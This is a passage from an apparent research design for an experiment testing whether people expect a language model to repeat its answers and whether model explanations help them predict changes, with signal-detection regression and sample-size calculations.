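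Researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three groups, which would see no explanations, the target model's own explanations, or explanations from a different model that gave the same original answer. Everyone would make 40 predictions, ten from each combination, and rate their confidence after each one. Unlike Hong and Roth's guidelines, the instructions shouldn't suggest that similar questions get the same answer. Researchers would tell half of each group that the model changes its answer half the time.

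A second block uses the evenly split questions. Each person sees a "yes" or a "no" at random and learns that the model gave both equally often. Finally, people give their own answers to all the follow-up questions they saw.

A single regression can estimate d′ and c, where c measures the lean towards "same". Let x be +½ if the model changed its answer and −½ if it didn't. Then:

z(probability of predicting a change) = −c + d′x

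For changed answers this gives z(H), and for unchanged answers z(F), so it is the same model as before in a more convenient form. Researchers can let c and d′ differ between the groups, and add terms for people who are generally better or more cautious and for questions that are generally harder. The main comparisons would be these:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| c is above zero without explanations, even among people who know the flip rate | People have answer-consistency bias |
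| c is above zero only among people who don't know the flip rate | People expect models to be more consistent than this one was on these questions |
| Explanations lower c but leave d′ unchanged | People expect more changes but don't know where |
| Explanations raise c | Explanations strengthen the expectation of a repeated answer |
| Both kinds of explanation raise d′ equally | People learn about the questions, or about models in general |
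| The model's own explanations raise d′ more | People learn something about this model in particular |
| On evenly split questions, people's predictions follow the answer they saw | The original answer anchors people |

H and F should appear alongside c and d′, so that readers can see how many changes people missed and how many they imagined.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect matters. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately:

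n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect would roughly quadruple the required sample size. Hong and Roth's volunteers made only 700 predictions in each phase.

Predictions by the same person aren't independent, so the required number is higher. If each person makes m predictions, and the correlation between two predictions by the same person is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. Each group then needs about 4,340 predictions, or 109 people.

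Judgments about the same question are also related, and Hase and Bansal's results show how much the two kinds of clustering together can reduce precision. Their estimate of average accuracy before explanations had a margin of error of 7.9 points, calculated by resampling both people and questions. If all 1,063 responses had been independent, the margin would have been about 2.9 points, so the responses gave only as much precision as about 144 independent ones. With the same loss of precision, the new experiment would need about 270 people in each group. That is probably too pessimistic, because the groups answer the same questions and differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Adding people can't fully make up for having too few questions, which is a reason to use 160 pairs rather than 40.

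Testing only whether the bias exists would take far fewer judgments. On a balanced set, the target model repeats exactly half its answers, so researchers need only compare how often people predict repetition with a known 50%. Detecting a rate of 60% takes about 190 independent judgments. Even with clustering as strong as in Hase and Bansal's data, about 36 people making 40 predictions each would be enough.
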